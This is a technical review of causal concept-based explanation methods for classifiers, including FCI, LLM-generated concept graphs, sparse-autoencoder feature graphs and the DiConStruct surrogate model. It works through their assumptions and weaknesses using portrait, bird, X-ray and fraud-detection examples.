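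This proof needs age, although the classifier never uses age directly. If we delete age from the table, no two of the remaining variables are independent, whatever we condition on. FCI therefore keeps all three edges and can only report gray hair o→ answer and wrinkles o→ answer. In general, FCI can report an arrow → only if some pair of variables is independent given a (possibly empty) set of the others.

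FCI is slow, and Colombo and colleagues consider it infeasible when the sets in step 4 contain more than about 30 variables. They propose a faster version, RFCI, which skips many of FCI's conditional independence tests and sometimes keeps edges that FCI would delete. FCI also assumes that the graph has no cycles.

### A missing concept and a two-headed edge

Sani and colleagues use FCI to explain classifiers, and they first try it on a simulation in which they know the causes. A research subject sees black-and-white images containing horizontal bars (H), vertical bars (V), circles (C) and rectangles (R), and either responds (Y = 1) or doesn't. The equations for each image are

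```
U1, U2  = independent random numbers between 0 and 1
P(H=1)  = U1         P(V=1) = 1 - U1         P(C=1) = U2
P(R=1)  = s(0.75*H + 0.5*C)
P(Y=1)  = s(-0.5 + 2.5*V + 1.75*C)

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(-t))
```

Only vertical bars and circles cause a response. Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images and trained a network to predict the response from the pixels. The network was right for 81% of 2,000 new images. The best possible rule is to predict a response whenever there is a vertical bar or a circle. Because the responses are partly random, even this rule is right only 81.4% of the time, as calculated from the equations. The network therefore probably learned something close to it.

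They then ran FCI on the network's answers and three of the shapes, leaving out circles to imitate an incomplete vocabulary. Two pairs of variables can be separated:

- Horizontal bars and the answer are independent given vertical bars.
- Vertical bars and rectangles are independent given horizontal bars.

The remaining edges form a ring, H – V – answer – R – H. The answer is not in the set that separated V from R, so it is a collider, and both of its edges have an arrowhead at the answer. R is not in the set that separated H from the answer, so it is a collider too. The edge between R and the answer therefore has an arrowhead at each end:

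```
H o-o V      V o→ answer      H o→ R      R ↔ answer
```

FCI correctly finds that vertical bars may cause the answer and that rectangles do not. Horizontal bars can affect the answer only through vertical bars, and the circles between H and V leave that possibility open. The two-headed edge shows that something outside the vocabulary affects both rectangles and the answer, but not what it is. An investigator could look for it in pictures with rectangles.

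A method based on associations would have misled her about horizontal bars. Under the best rule, the answer is "response" for 67% of the images with a horizontal bar and 83% of those without, because horizontal bars tend to occur where vertical bars don't. (Sani and colleagues write that horizontal bars are independent of the response when nothing is held constant, but by their own equations this is true only given vertical bars.)

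The hidden cause was detectable only because the vocabulary included horizontal bars, which the network doesn't use. Without them, vertical bars and rectangles can't be separated, and FCI would show only that both may be causes. Adding concepts that seem irrelevant to the classifier can therefore make the graph more informative.

The result is also more fragile than one would expect from the reasoning. Under the best rule, the answer is "response" for 76% of images with a rectangle and 73% of images without. The figures are close because two influences nearly cancel out. Circles make both rectangles and responses more common, while horizontal bars make rectangles more common but tend to replace the vertical bars that cause responses. This near-cancellation comes close to violating faithfulness. FCI first tests whether rectangles are associated with the answer, without holding anything constant.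 With 5,000 images and the usual 5% threshold, that test would miss a difference this small about four times in ten. FCI would then delete the edge and, with it, the evidence of a missing cause. Sani and colleagues report one successful run but not how often FCI succeeds.

### Birds and chest X-rays

The two studies with real images follow the same procedure. Sani and colleagues run FCI on the annotated concepts and the network's predictions, with the constraint that the prediction can't cause any concept. They repeat this on bootstrap samples, which they draw at random from the original images with replacement. For each concept, they compute the share of samples in which the edge to the prediction is → or o→, and call this the edge's stability.

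| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Nine groups of species | Pneumonia or not |
| Images | 3,538 | 239 |
| Accuracy on held-out images | 86.6% | 74.6% |
| Concepts | 26 attributes | 7 radiological findings |
| Bootstrap samples | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable edges | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis, infiltration, effusion |

Sani and colleagues combined the original 312 bird attributes into 26. For example, they turned four yes-or-no attributes for back pattern into one attribute with five values, including one for missing information. They also merged similar colours, such as gray, black and brown. The wings and tail seem sensible features for telling groups of birds apart. In the X-rays, atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, and infiltration is a cloudy area in the lung tissue. Both are clinically relevant to pneumonia, as is effusion. Findings that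 probably aren't relevant, such as nodules, had less stable edges. Sani and colleagues find the results useful but call this assessment subjective and note that they have no expertise in birds or lungs.

A stable edge isn't necessarily evidence of a cause, because the count includes o→ edges, which a hidden cause alone may explain. We should expect mostly such edges for the birds. A bird's species affects all of its attributes, but species isn't in the table, just as age was missing from the reduced portrait table. Unless a few attributes identify the species almost exactly, the others should remain associated with each other whatever we hold constant. With unlimited data, FCI would then be unable to separate any pair of attributes and could not prove that any of them is a cause. It did draw definite arrows in some samples, probably because the tests missed weak associations. Adding the true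 species to the table might help, as long as it doesn't determine any attribute exactly.

Missing edges are also weak evidence, since FCI treats a failure to detect an association as independence. Sani and colleagues held at most four attributes constant at once, because larger sets make the tests unreliable. According to Colombo and colleagues, such a limit by itself makes the output less informative but not wrong. But even four attributes with five values each divide 3,538 images into 625 groups, with an average of fewer than six images each. A test on such small groups could easily miss a real influence on the prediction. Merging the colours can cause the opposite error, a false edge. Two birds with "dark" backs may have backs of different colours, so holding the merged attribute constant can leave some of the association due to back colour.

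The X-ray study has a more serious problem, which is that its comparison images came from patients whose reports mentioned no findings, so all seven concepts are absent from those images. A network that recognised pneumonia from some other sign, without using effusion at all, would still give answers associated with effusion, because effusion occurs only with pneumonia in this sample. Such an association is easiest to detect for common findings, so their frequency alone could explain part of the ranking.

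Bootstrapping doesn't help, since every sample comes from the same 239 images. The arrows could also be wrong, because Sani and colleagues exclude selection effects, which arise when the variables influence which cases enter the data. If we allow for these effects, as Colombo and colleagues do, a tail at effusion means that effusion causes either the prediction or the image's inclusion in the sample. In this study, effusion does affect inclusion, because an image that shows it can't be used as a comparison. Comparison images from patients with other lung conditions would have made a better test.

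Both studies also depend on existing annotations. Sani and colleagues tried to extract the concepts automatically, but none of the methods they considered was suitable. Some produced features that a person might not recognise, and others needed labelled objects for training. One family of methods learns the smallest edit to an image that changes the prediction, but that edit doesn't yield a concept that one could mark in other images.

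### Concepts and edits from the model itself

When the classifier is a large language model, it can propose concepts and mark them in texts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use this to build a model graph that runs from the text through the concepts to the prediction. (COAT, an earlier method in which a language model also proposes concepts, aims for a graph of the real world instead.) Their method has four phases:

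1. The model classifies every text. From here on, its own answers replace the correct labels.
2. The model looks at small batches of texts from each predicted class and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. It then marks which classes each concept supports in each text.
3. The model rewrites the texts, one concept at a time, to produce combinations of concepts that are rare or missing in the original collection.
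4. A causal discovery algorithm called σ-CG infers the graph from the expanded collection.

A concept's value is the set of classes it supports. In a description of a patient who may have migraine, sinusitis or influenza, the model might mark "headache" as a sign of migraine and sinusitis. Three classes give eight possible values, from supporting none to all three. The method drops a concept if its value rarely distinguishes between the classes.

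In the third phase, each text starts a chain of 11 steps. At each step, the method goes through the concepts in turn, picks a class at random and asks the model to change whether the concept supports that class. For example, the model might be asked to rewrite "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" so that sensitivity to light no longer suggests migraine. A rewrite that passes the acceptance check described earlier (the target concept changed and few others did) becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. One text can contribute up to 11 new texts per concept.

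Unlike FCI, σ-CG allows cycles. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues chose it because they see no reason to rule out two concepts influencing each other. For example, a model might rate a film review as more enthusiastic because the acting sounds good, and rate the acting more highly because the review sounds enthusiastic. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) presents another extension of this kind, which also allows for hidden variables and selection. The drawback of allowing cycles is that an arrow in one direction no longer rules out an arrow in the other. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also impose some of the structure: nothing may cause the text, the prediction may not cause anything, and the text may affect the prediction only through the concepts.

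They applied the method to three models (Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B) on three tasks: diagnosing patients from 1,448 synthetic descriptions in the LIBERTy benchmark, classifying 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative, and judging which of two answers to a question from Reddit was better. The reasons for preferring one answer depend on the question, so the third task required a separate graph for each question. Swapping the order of the answers changed more than 30% of the models' judgements, so the researchers used both orders.

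For the patients, the three models proposed nearly the same concepts but connected them differently. All three listed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and sensitivity to light, and two added fatigue. For the film reviews, all three proposed "enjoyment", but most of the other concepts differed. Gemini's list included sincerity and focus, and GPT-OSS's included tone and recommendation.

### What prediction from parents can test

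No one knows the true graph of a language model's reasoning, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test the graphs indirectly. They argue that if the graph is right, a variable's parents (the concepts with an arrow into it) should predict it better than other concepts do. For each variable, they fit a logistic regression to predict it from its parents, then from every set of concepts that leaves out at least one parent. The table gives the accuracy for the model's final prediction, first from its parents and then averaged over the other sets.

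| Model | Diagnosis (chance 0.33) | Film reviews (chance 0.50) | Preferred answer (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.62 |

The parents did better in all nine cases, by 2 to 8 percentage points. They also did better when the variable was a concept, by 1 to 11 points. Depending on the model and task, they ranked among the three best sets for the final prediction in 50% to 100% of the cases, compared with about 12% expected for random sets. The graphs therefore contain some information about which concepts go with which predictions.

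However, the average is easy to beat. Suppose there are five concepts and three of them are parents. Of the 27 non-empty sets that leave out a parent, 15 have fewer than three concepts, so they provide less information. The comparison also excludes every set that contains all the parents plus other concepts. Those sets would test the central claim, because if the parents account for the influence of the other concepts, adding another concept shouldn't improve the prediction. A second experiment includes these larger sets but averages them together with the small ones.

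The test also can't establish the direction of the arrows. In the portraits, age predicts wrinkles with 90% accuracy and gray hair with 80%, while wrinkles and gray hair predict each other with 74%. The true graph, in which age is the only parent of both, passes the test because age predicts each of them better than the other does. But a wrong graph, in which wrinkles cause age and age causes gray hair, also passes every comparison. Wrinkles predict age with 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for gray hair, and age still predicts gray hair better than wrinkles do.

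Even a correct graph can fail to identify the best predictor, because an effect can predict a variable better than a cause does. If gray hair caused age and age caused wrinkles, with the same frequencies, gray hair would be the parent of age, but wrinkles would predict age better.

The method fixes the direction of the arrows into the final prediction in advance, so they don't have this problem, but the concepts may not be steps towards the prediction. The model marks the concepts in response to one prompt and classifies the text in response to another. Both responses depend on the text, and nothing shows that the classification uses the marks. The model might classify the text as influenza from the description as a whole and then, when asked about fever, mark it as a sign of influenza. The graph would still have an arrow from fever to the prediction, because the method allows no other explanation.

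The way the model marks concepts makes this worse. "Fever supports influenza" is already close to a diagnosis, and "enjoyment supports positive" is almost the same as calling the review positive. The parents should therefore predict the model's answers very well, but for the diagnoses they are right at most 67% of the time, so the graph only partly accounts for them. Either the model relies on something that isn't among the concepts, or its marks are unreliable, or it combines them in a way that a logistic regression can't capture.

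### What the edits do to the data

Rewriting the texts changes the associations from which σ-CG infers the arrows. Fever and fatigue often occur together in real patients, but the method chooses the changes to each at random. If the model carried out every request without side effects, whether fever suggests influenza would soon become independent of whether fatigue does. Any arrow between the two would therefore have to come from imperfect editing, such as failed requests or side effects that passed the acceptance rule.

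These side effects can be informative. If the model can't remove the fever from a description without also changing its assessment of the fatigue, its assessment of one symptom may depend on the other. But the rule rejects an edit that changes several other concepts, so the evidence is least complete for the most influential concepts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the model's errors can carry over into the graph because it evaluates its own edits, and they suggest human audits or checks by other models.

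They report that regressions trained on the original and edited texts together were more accurate than those trained on the original texts alone. However, they had also added edited texts to the test set, which favours models trained on such texts. The graphs also became more stable as the number of edits grew. For Gemini and Qwen, further edits eventually left the graph unchanged, while for GPT-OSS a few edges kept changing. As with the bootstrap samples, this stability rules out some random error but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

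The procedure also leaves some of its best evidence unused. Each accepted edit gives two texts that differ mainly in one concept, along with the model's prediction for each. Comparing the predictions, as Gat and colleagues do, would estimate that concept's effect without a graph. The method instead pools all the texts and treats them as separate observations. The graph can describe relations between concepts that this comparison would miss, but Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested only the immediate parents of each variable, not longer chains of influence.

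### Graphs over sparse-autoencoder features

A graph can also connect concepts found among the activations. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, trained sparse autoencoders with 256 units on one layer of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, using 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. For each benchmark, they took the 64 units that were active most often and looked for weights W with which each unit's activation is approximately a weighted sum of the others:

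```
minimise  ||C - C*W||² + λ1 * (sum of |W|) + λ2 * (penalty for cycles)
```

C holds the activations, and each nonzero weight is an arrow. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 arrows. To test them, Meherab and colleagues used the fitted weights to calculate how much setting a unit to zero would change, on average, the units it points to. Units with many outgoing arrows had on average 5.7 times the effect of randomly chosen ones. But they never altered an activation inside GPT-2, so the test shows only that the graph is internally consistent. The ratio is also large because many of the random units have no outgoing arrows, and hence no effect in this calculation. Meherab and colleagues call their average a lower bound because they cap each ratio at 10. But they add that it would be cleaner to draw the random units only from those with outgoing arrows, and this would probably lower the ratio.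 The direction of the arrows is doubtful too. For two associated units, the squared error is smaller when the arrow points to the one whose activation varies more, so rescaling a unit could reverse its arrows. If both vary equally, the two directions fit equally well. Finally, the method assumes no hidden causes, although it leaves out three quarters of the units and every other layer of the network.

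## Fitting a surrogate causal model that explains single predictions

FCI produces one graph for a whole collection and doesn't give the sizes of the effects. A fraud analyst deciding about one blocked order needs to know what mattered for that order. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) takes concept labels and a causal graph and trains a structural causal model (SCM) to imitate the classifier's scores. Unlike the framework of Bjøru and colleagues, it doesn't need an image generator or an expert's equations.

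### Concept bottlenecks and distillation

DiConStruct is an alternative to the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts a list of concepts from the input and then predicts the class from those values alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g maps the input to concepts and f maps concepts to the answer. They compare three ways to train it:

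- Independent training teaches f from the annotated concepts, although in use f receives g's predictions.
- Sequential training teaches g first and then teaches f from g's predictions.
- Joint training teaches both at once, minimising the error in the class plus λ times the error in the concepts.

A user can overwrite a predicted concept and see how the model's answer changes. This intervenes on a value inside the model, not on the world. For example, correcting the model's value for swelling in a knee may make its arthritis grade more accurate, even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

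The bottleneck can reduce accuracy. With 112 attributes and 200 bird species, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and the sequential model 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. There is also some doubt about what the models learn. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

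An organisation that won't accept lower accuracy can keep its classifier and train a surrogate on the classifier's scores, which is called distillation. Bento and colleagues did this at Feedzai, the fraud-detection company where most of DiConStruct's developers also work. Their surrogate, ConceptDistil, predicts the concepts and then computes the score as a weighted average of them. The weights depend on the input but are always positive, so a good customer history could never lower the fraud score.

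With distillation, the trade-off affects the explanation's fidelity rather than the classifier's performance. A network trained only to imitate a neural fraud classifier reached a fidelity of 98.4%, while ConceptDistil, which was also trained to predict the concepts, reached 97.1%. DiConStruct also imitates the classifier and predicts the concepts, but it replaces ConceptDistil's weighted average with a structural causal model (SCM).

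### From noise to concepts to score

The first part of DiConStruct is a network that reads the input and outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each concept. These numbers, u_1 to u_K, serve as the SCM's noise terms.

As in the framework of Bjøru and colleagues, the noise terms should be independent of each other. A second network, the discriminator, pushes them towards independence. During training, the method takes the noise values for a batch of inputs and shuffles each concept's values separately, which breaks any association between them. The discriminator learns to tell real combinations from shuffled ones, and the first network pays a penalty when it succeeds:

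```
L_E = average over real combinations u of log [ D(u) / (1 - D(u)) ]
```

D(u) is the discriminator's probability that u is real. If it can't tell the difference, D(u) is 0.5 and the penalty is zero.

The structural equations work with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 - p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5, about 2 for p = 0.88 and about -2 for p = 0.12. In these units, the equations are sums:

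```
concept k = b_k + u_k + sum over its parents j of  w_jk * concept j
score     = b         + sum over its parents j of  w_j  * concept j
```

The model computes each concept after its parents in the graph. The score has no noise term, so the concepts with an arrow into it must determine it completely.

In the global variant, the weights are the same for every input. In the local variant, small networks compute each weight from the noise values and the classifier's own score, so every input gets its own set of weights. Everything trains together on a loss with three parts:

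```
loss = γ * L_E + β * L_C + L_D
```

L_C is the error in the predicted concepts, L_D is the disagreement with the classifier's scores, and γ and β set the balance.

Without the independence penalty L_E, the weights between concepts would be close to arbitrary, because the other two parts do little to determine them. Suppose a portrait should get log-odds of 2 for gray hair, and age, its only parent, also has log-odds of 2. The noise must contribute 1 if the weight from age to gray hair is 0.5, and -4 if the weight is 3. The first network can produce either number, so both weights give the same predictions.

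Moreira and colleagues trained versions with and without the penalty. The two hardly differ in fidelity or concept accuracy, which is unsurprising because neither measure tests these weights. Independence also doesn't always determine an arrow's direction. If two concepts' log-odds follow a joint normal distribution, each direction of the arrow has a weight that makes the noise independent.

### One attribution by hand

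Take the portrait graph again, and suppose that training the global variant gave these equations, all in log-odds:

```
gray hair = noise + 0.5 * age
wrinkles  = noise + 0.5 * age
score     = -1 + 1.0 * gray hair + 0.5 * wrinkles
```

For one portrait, the noise is 2 for age, 1 for gray hair and 1 for wrinkles. All three concepts then have log-odds of 2. The score also has log-odds of 2 (-1 + 2 + 1), which is a probability of 0.881.

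To measure gray hair's contribution, the method uses abduction, action and prediction. Abduction is easy here because the first network has already supplied the noise for this portrait. The action step disconnects gray hair from age and sets it to a new value. Moreira and colleagues use the 5th percentile of the concept's values in the training data for "absent" and the 95th for "present". Let these be -2 and 2. In the prediction step, the score without gray hair is -1 - 2 + 1 = -2, which gives a probability of 0.119. Subtracting the original probability gives the attribution for removing gray hair, 0.119 - 0.881 = -0.762. Setting gray hair to "present" changes nothing because its value is already 2.

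The same calculation gives -0.381 for removing wrinkles. For their bar charts, Moreira and colleagues add the absolute values of the two attributions for each concept. The charts therefore show how much a concept matters but not whether its presence raises or lowers the score.

### A direct effect called a total effect

Moreira and colleagues call the attribution a "total concept effect" and introduce it as a measure of the total causal effect. But they say to hold all other concepts fixed in the prediction step, which gives the direct effect. The two effects differ for age in the portrait example. If the change passes along the arrows, removing old age lowers gray hair and wrinkles to 1 - 1 = 0 each, and the score falls to -1, a probability of 0.269.

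| Concept set to "absent" | Other concepts fixed | Change passed along the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Gray hair | -0.762 | -0.762 |
| Wrinkles | -0.381 | -0.381 |
| Age | 0 | -0.612 |

An appendix to *DiConStruct* mentions that the graph allows both direct and indirect effects to be used as attributions, but it gives no other procedure, so the published attributions are best read as direct effects. A reader who took the name literally would conclude that age made no difference to this portrait's score.

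The problem also affects the one fraud explanation that Moreira and colleagues discuss in detail. In its graph, the absence of a good customer history makes several suspicious concepts more likely. An analyst can see this influence in the graph, but the attribution for customer history omits it. The SCM already contains everything needed to fix this by recomputing the downstream concepts with the noise unchanged.

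### Birds and fraudulent orders

The bird classifier detects warblers, which make up 12.6% of the photographs. Moreira and colleagues chose the seven yes-or-no concepts most strongly associated with the classifier's score, such as a black eye or a short bill. The fraud data are 5.5 million orders from an online retailer, with six concepts, such as "suspicious device". The two fraud classifiers were a neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

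The surrogates for fraud used only the orders the detection system was most uncertain about. Each classifier had four graphs, three from causal discovery algorithms and one with no arrows between concepts. With 50 random settings for each combination of variant, graph and classifier, there were 2,400 surrogates in total.

The table gives fidelity on test data, measured as 1 minus the average absolute difference from the classifier's score. The DiConStruct figures are for versions without the independence penalty. For LightGBM, they cover all four graphs.

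| Surrogate | Birds | Fraud, neural network | Fraud, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, local | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.4–99.5% |
| DiConStruct, global | 94.3% | 96.6% | 92.0–92.5% |
| Distilled concept bottleneck model | 93.9% | 96.2% | – |
| Network trained only to imitate | 96.3% | 97.9% | 90.8% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. A surrogate that always answered 0 would have an average error equal to the classifier's average score. If that average matches the share of warblers, such a surrogate would have a fidelity of 87.4% on the birds. The global variant's 0.4-point lead over the distilled bottleneck model is also smaller than the variation between repeated searches for good settings. Adding the causal graph didn't reduce fidelity, but it didn't clearly improve it either.

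Concept accuracy is a bigger concern. The global variant was right about 75.4% of the bird concepts and 82.6% of the fraud concepts. Based on the published frequencies, always giving the more common answer would be right about 66% of the time for the birds and 82% for the fraud data, so the yes-or-no fraud predictions are barely better than answering "absent" every time. The underlying probabilities are more informative. A network trained only to predict the fraud concepts had a mean area under the ROC curve of 78.5%, where 50% is chance. Even so, when an explanation includes "suspicious device", another analyst reviewing the same case might disagree.

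The fraud labels are partly responsible. Analysts labelled 2,643 orders, and models trained on 1,934 of these labelled the rest. The models' inputs also included manual decisions made during or after the original fraud review, so they could have learned to mark a device as suspicious because someone had rejected the order. The concept would then be associated with fraud for reasons unrelated to the device.

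A surrogate leaves the classifier's performance unchanged, and Moreira and colleagues contrast this with the lower performance of a jointly trained bottleneck model. With 5% false alarms, the bottleneck model detected 67.3% of the warblers in the test set, compared with 79.1% for the classifier. On the validation set, however, the bottleneck model did slightly better, detecting 79.3% against 77.9%. That set contained only about 150 warblers, so choosing the best settings on it may have favoured models that happened to suit it.

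On the fraud data, the bottleneck model detected 47.5% of the fraud and the neural network 63.4%. This comparison seems unfair, because Moreira and colleagues trained and tested their bottleneck models on the uncertain orders, while the classifiers' figures appear to come from the full test set. Their figure for LightGBM, 68.3%, matches the one Bento and colleagues report for that set. Bento and colleagues' own bottleneck model detected 60.6% of the fraud in that set, and their neural network 65.6%. A loss of about 5 points is more believable than one of 16, though it may still be too much for a retailer.

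### The classifier's score as an input

The local variant reproduces the classifier's scores better than a network trained only to do that. Moreira and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the networks that compute the variant's weights can receive the classifier's score as an input. They treated this input as optional, and the surrogates that used it form a separate cluster with very high fidelity. They do not report a separate average for local surrogates without it, which one would need to judge the method.

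With this input, a surrogate can reproduce the score through a concept that the classifier ignores. Suppose the only concept with an arrow to the score is "wears a hat", the constant b is 0, and the classifier's score for a portrait has log-odds of 2. If the hat has log-odds of 0.5, a weight of 4 reproduces the score. For another portrait with the same score and log-odds of -0.5 for the hat, a weight of -4 does the same. Fidelity is perfect in both cases, but the attributions are wrong because the classifier ignores hats. Setting the hat to "absent" (log-odds of -2) lowers the surrogate's score for the first portrait from 0.881 to almost 0 and raises its score for the second to almost 1.

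There is no evidence that the trained surrogates went this far, but their fidelity results are worrying. When the fraud classifier changed from a neural network to LightGBM, fidelity fell by about 4 points for the global variant and 7 for the network trained only to imitate, but stayed above 99% for the local variant. The local variant's fidelity seems to depend little on how hard the classifier is to imitate.

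Moreira and colleagues also measure the variance of the attributions across inputs, and regard a high value as evidence that the explanations are specific to each case. When a fraud concept was set to "present", the attributions had a variance of 0.33 under the local variant and 0.06 under the global variant. Some variation is desirable, but meaningless attributions would vary too. Numbers drawn uniformly at random from between -1 and 1 also have a variance of 0.33.

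Removing the score from the inputs would only partly solve the problem. The weights would still depend on the noise values, which come from the input and could carry enough information to reconstruct the score. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) uses a stricter design, setting the surrogate's parameters directly from the concepts and their importance scores. Because the surrogate has no parameters left to train, training can't make up for a poor explanation.

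*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation as a surrogate and judges it by how well it answers a chosen set of causal questions about the system. Fidelity measures only how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's score for an unaltered input. An attribution predicts what the score would be if a concept changed, and Moreira and colleagues didn't compare these predictions with the classifier's scores for altered birds or orders.

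### Later designs

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same structure for the classifier itself. A network turns the input into a noise vector for each concept, and the model then follows a causal graph to compute the prediction. Each concept that has parents is a weighted sum of them, with weights that other networks compute from the noise. Because this model makes the predictions, its weights are part of the actual computation, and there is no separate classifier that they could misrepresent.

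DiConStruct has been criticised because it may disagree with the classifier it explains, as any surrogate may. It has also been criticised for relying only on observational data. This describes the experiments more accurately than the method, which can also use a causal graph drawn by an expert.

De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function regardless of the graph, so high accuracy is not evidence that the arrows are right. They claim only to approximate the results of the true structural equations well enough for reliable interventions, not to recover the equations themselves. That is reasonable for interventions on the model's own concepts, but predicting what would happen to a patient who stopped smoking would also require the graph and the weights to match the world.

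Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, instead attach new concept and output layers to a frozen network. Their method, CCW-Net, reads the network's last hidden layer, so query-only access isn't enough, and it has no arrows between concepts. Each concept is a vector whose length indicates whether the concept is present and whose direction describes how it appears. Three main additions to the loss shape the effects of the concepts on the output:

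- Necessity: switching on an absent concept should leave the output unchanged.
- Sufficiency: the contributions of the present concepts should add up to the correct output.
- Independence: the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the total change in output.

Rountree and colleagues then measure how much of the effect on the output comes from concepts that are present. In an aircraft-control task, two of the four concepts are present at any time. An earlier wrapper predicted the concepts with over 90% accuracy, but the present concepts accounted for only 50% of the effect, the share expected if all four contributed equally. With CCW-Net, they accounted for 94.5%, or 88.1% without the additional losses, so most of the improvement came from the architecture.

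A test on birds set each concept in a concept bottleneck model to "absent" in turn. This should change little when the concept is already absent, yet 58.4% of the effect came from concepts labelled absent, even though the model predicted 97.7% of the concepts correctly. The model therefore seems to respond to small differences among low concept values, which may carry information unrelated to the concept. Moreira and colleagues expect their SCM to reduce this leakage but haven't measured whether it does.

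The absence of a concept can be a good reason for a prediction. In the handwritten letters example, an E has no right stroke, and adding one turns it into a B. The necessity loss trains the model to give the same output after such a change, so it may make the model worse at answering "what if this concept had been present?", one of the two questions that DiConStruct's attributions address.

Rountree and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong concept labels. In the aircraft task, 10% label noise reduced the share of the effect carried by present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%. If DiConStruct is similarly sensitive, the machine-made labels in the fraud experiment could have distorted its attributions without visibly lowering concept accuracy.

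## Choosing between a supplied graph and a learned one

DiConStruct accepts a causal graph from an expert or from a causal discovery algorithm. The same choice arises with any method that estimates total effects, and it matters because several graphs can fit the data equally well but give different effects for the same concept.

### Three graphs for the same portraits

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. For graphs without hidden variables or cycles, this happens exactly when they have edges between the same pairs of variables and share the same colliders whose two causes have no edge between them. Independence tests cannot distinguish equivalent graphs, however much observational data is available.

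In the portrait example, O is being old, G is gray hair and W is wrinkles. Consider the graphs G ← O → W, G → O → W and W → O → G, each with arrows from G and W to the score. They have the same four edges, and the score is the only collider in each. They can also reproduce every frequency in the collection. In G → O → W, half of the people have gray hair, 80% of those are old, and 90% of old people have wrinkles, so 36% of everyone is old, gray and wrinkled. The original graph gives the same 36%. (The remaining way to direct the edges, G → O ← W, is not equivalent, because it would make gray hair and wrinkles independent.)

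Being old affects the score only through the concepts downstream of it. In G ← O → W, making people old makes both gray hair and wrinkles more common, which adds 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 to the mean score. In G → O → W, gray hair is upstream of age, so making people old changes only their wrinkles and adds 0.16. In W → O → G, it changes only their hair and adds 0.36. The table gives the total effect of each concept on the mean score.

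| Graph | Being old | Gray hair | Wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ← O → W | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| G → O → W | 0.16 | 0.696 | 0.20 |
| W → O → G | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.488 |
| No arrows between concepts | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The graph without arrows between concepts doesn't fit the data. It implies that 25% of people have both gray hair and wrinkles, while the true figure is 37%. Yet it gives the right effects for gray hair and wrinkles. The graph G → O → W fits the data perfectly but gets two of the three effects wrong.

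### Which experiment would settle it

Moreira and colleagues, like Sani and colleagues, rule out arrows from the prediction to the concepts. This rule doesn't help with the portraits, because it only directs the edges that touch the score. Those edges already have the same direction in all three equivalent graphs, which differ in the direction of the edges between age and its neighbours.

Running the classifier on edited portraits doesn't help either. All three graphs agree on the direct effects of gray hair and wrinkles. The disputed arrows describe how people age, so the experiment has to change the people:

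| Experiment | G ← O → W | G → O → W | W → O → G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change people's age | Hair and wrinkles change | Only wrinkles change | Only hair changes |
| Dye people's hair | Nothing else changes | Age and wrinkles change | Nothing else changes |
| Smooth people's wrinkles | Nothing else changes | Nothing else changes | Age and hair change |

Changing people's age would distinguish all three graphs at once, but nobody can do it. Dyeing hair and smoothing wrinkles would together distinguish them too, but we already know what the results would be. Experiments are worth running for other concepts. For example, a restaurant could test whether rude service lowers guests' opinion of the food by assigning guests to waiters at random and comparing their ratings of the same dishes.

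### What each source gets wrong

A supplied graph relies on domain knowledge, which may not include how the classifier works. A dermatologist can say how age affects the skin, but not which features a particular network uses. She might draw an arrow from irregular streaks to the melanoma prediction because doctors look for them, even if the network relies on the rulers in the photographs instead. The two kinds of arrows should therefore often come from different sources, with domain knowledge informing those between concepts and experiments on the classifier directly testing those into the prediction.

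A learned graph needs concept labels for many cases, and it can lack an arrow because a test missed a weak association. Unmeasured causes are a more serious problem. Suppose we delete age from the portrait data and use an algorithm that assumes there are no hidden common causes. Gray hair and wrinkles are still associated, so the algorithm has to connect them. Either direction makes one of the two effects wrong. Drawing G → W gives gray hair an effect of 0.696 instead of 0.60, and drawing W → G gives wrinkles an effect of 0.488 instead of 0.20. FCI avoids this mistake only by leaving every arrow undecided.

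Causal discovery also works only with the concepts it receives. As Moreira and colleagues point out, it can't make up for an incomplete list.

### Four graphs for the same classifier

Moreira and colleagues report separate results for each of their four graphs, which makes it possible to see how much the source of the graph matters. Besides PC, they used two other discovery algorithms:

- ICA-LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise that doesn't follow a normal distribution. If this holds, it can direct edges that independence tests leave open.
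- NO TEARS fits weights between the variables while ruling out cycles, much as Meherab and colleagues did.

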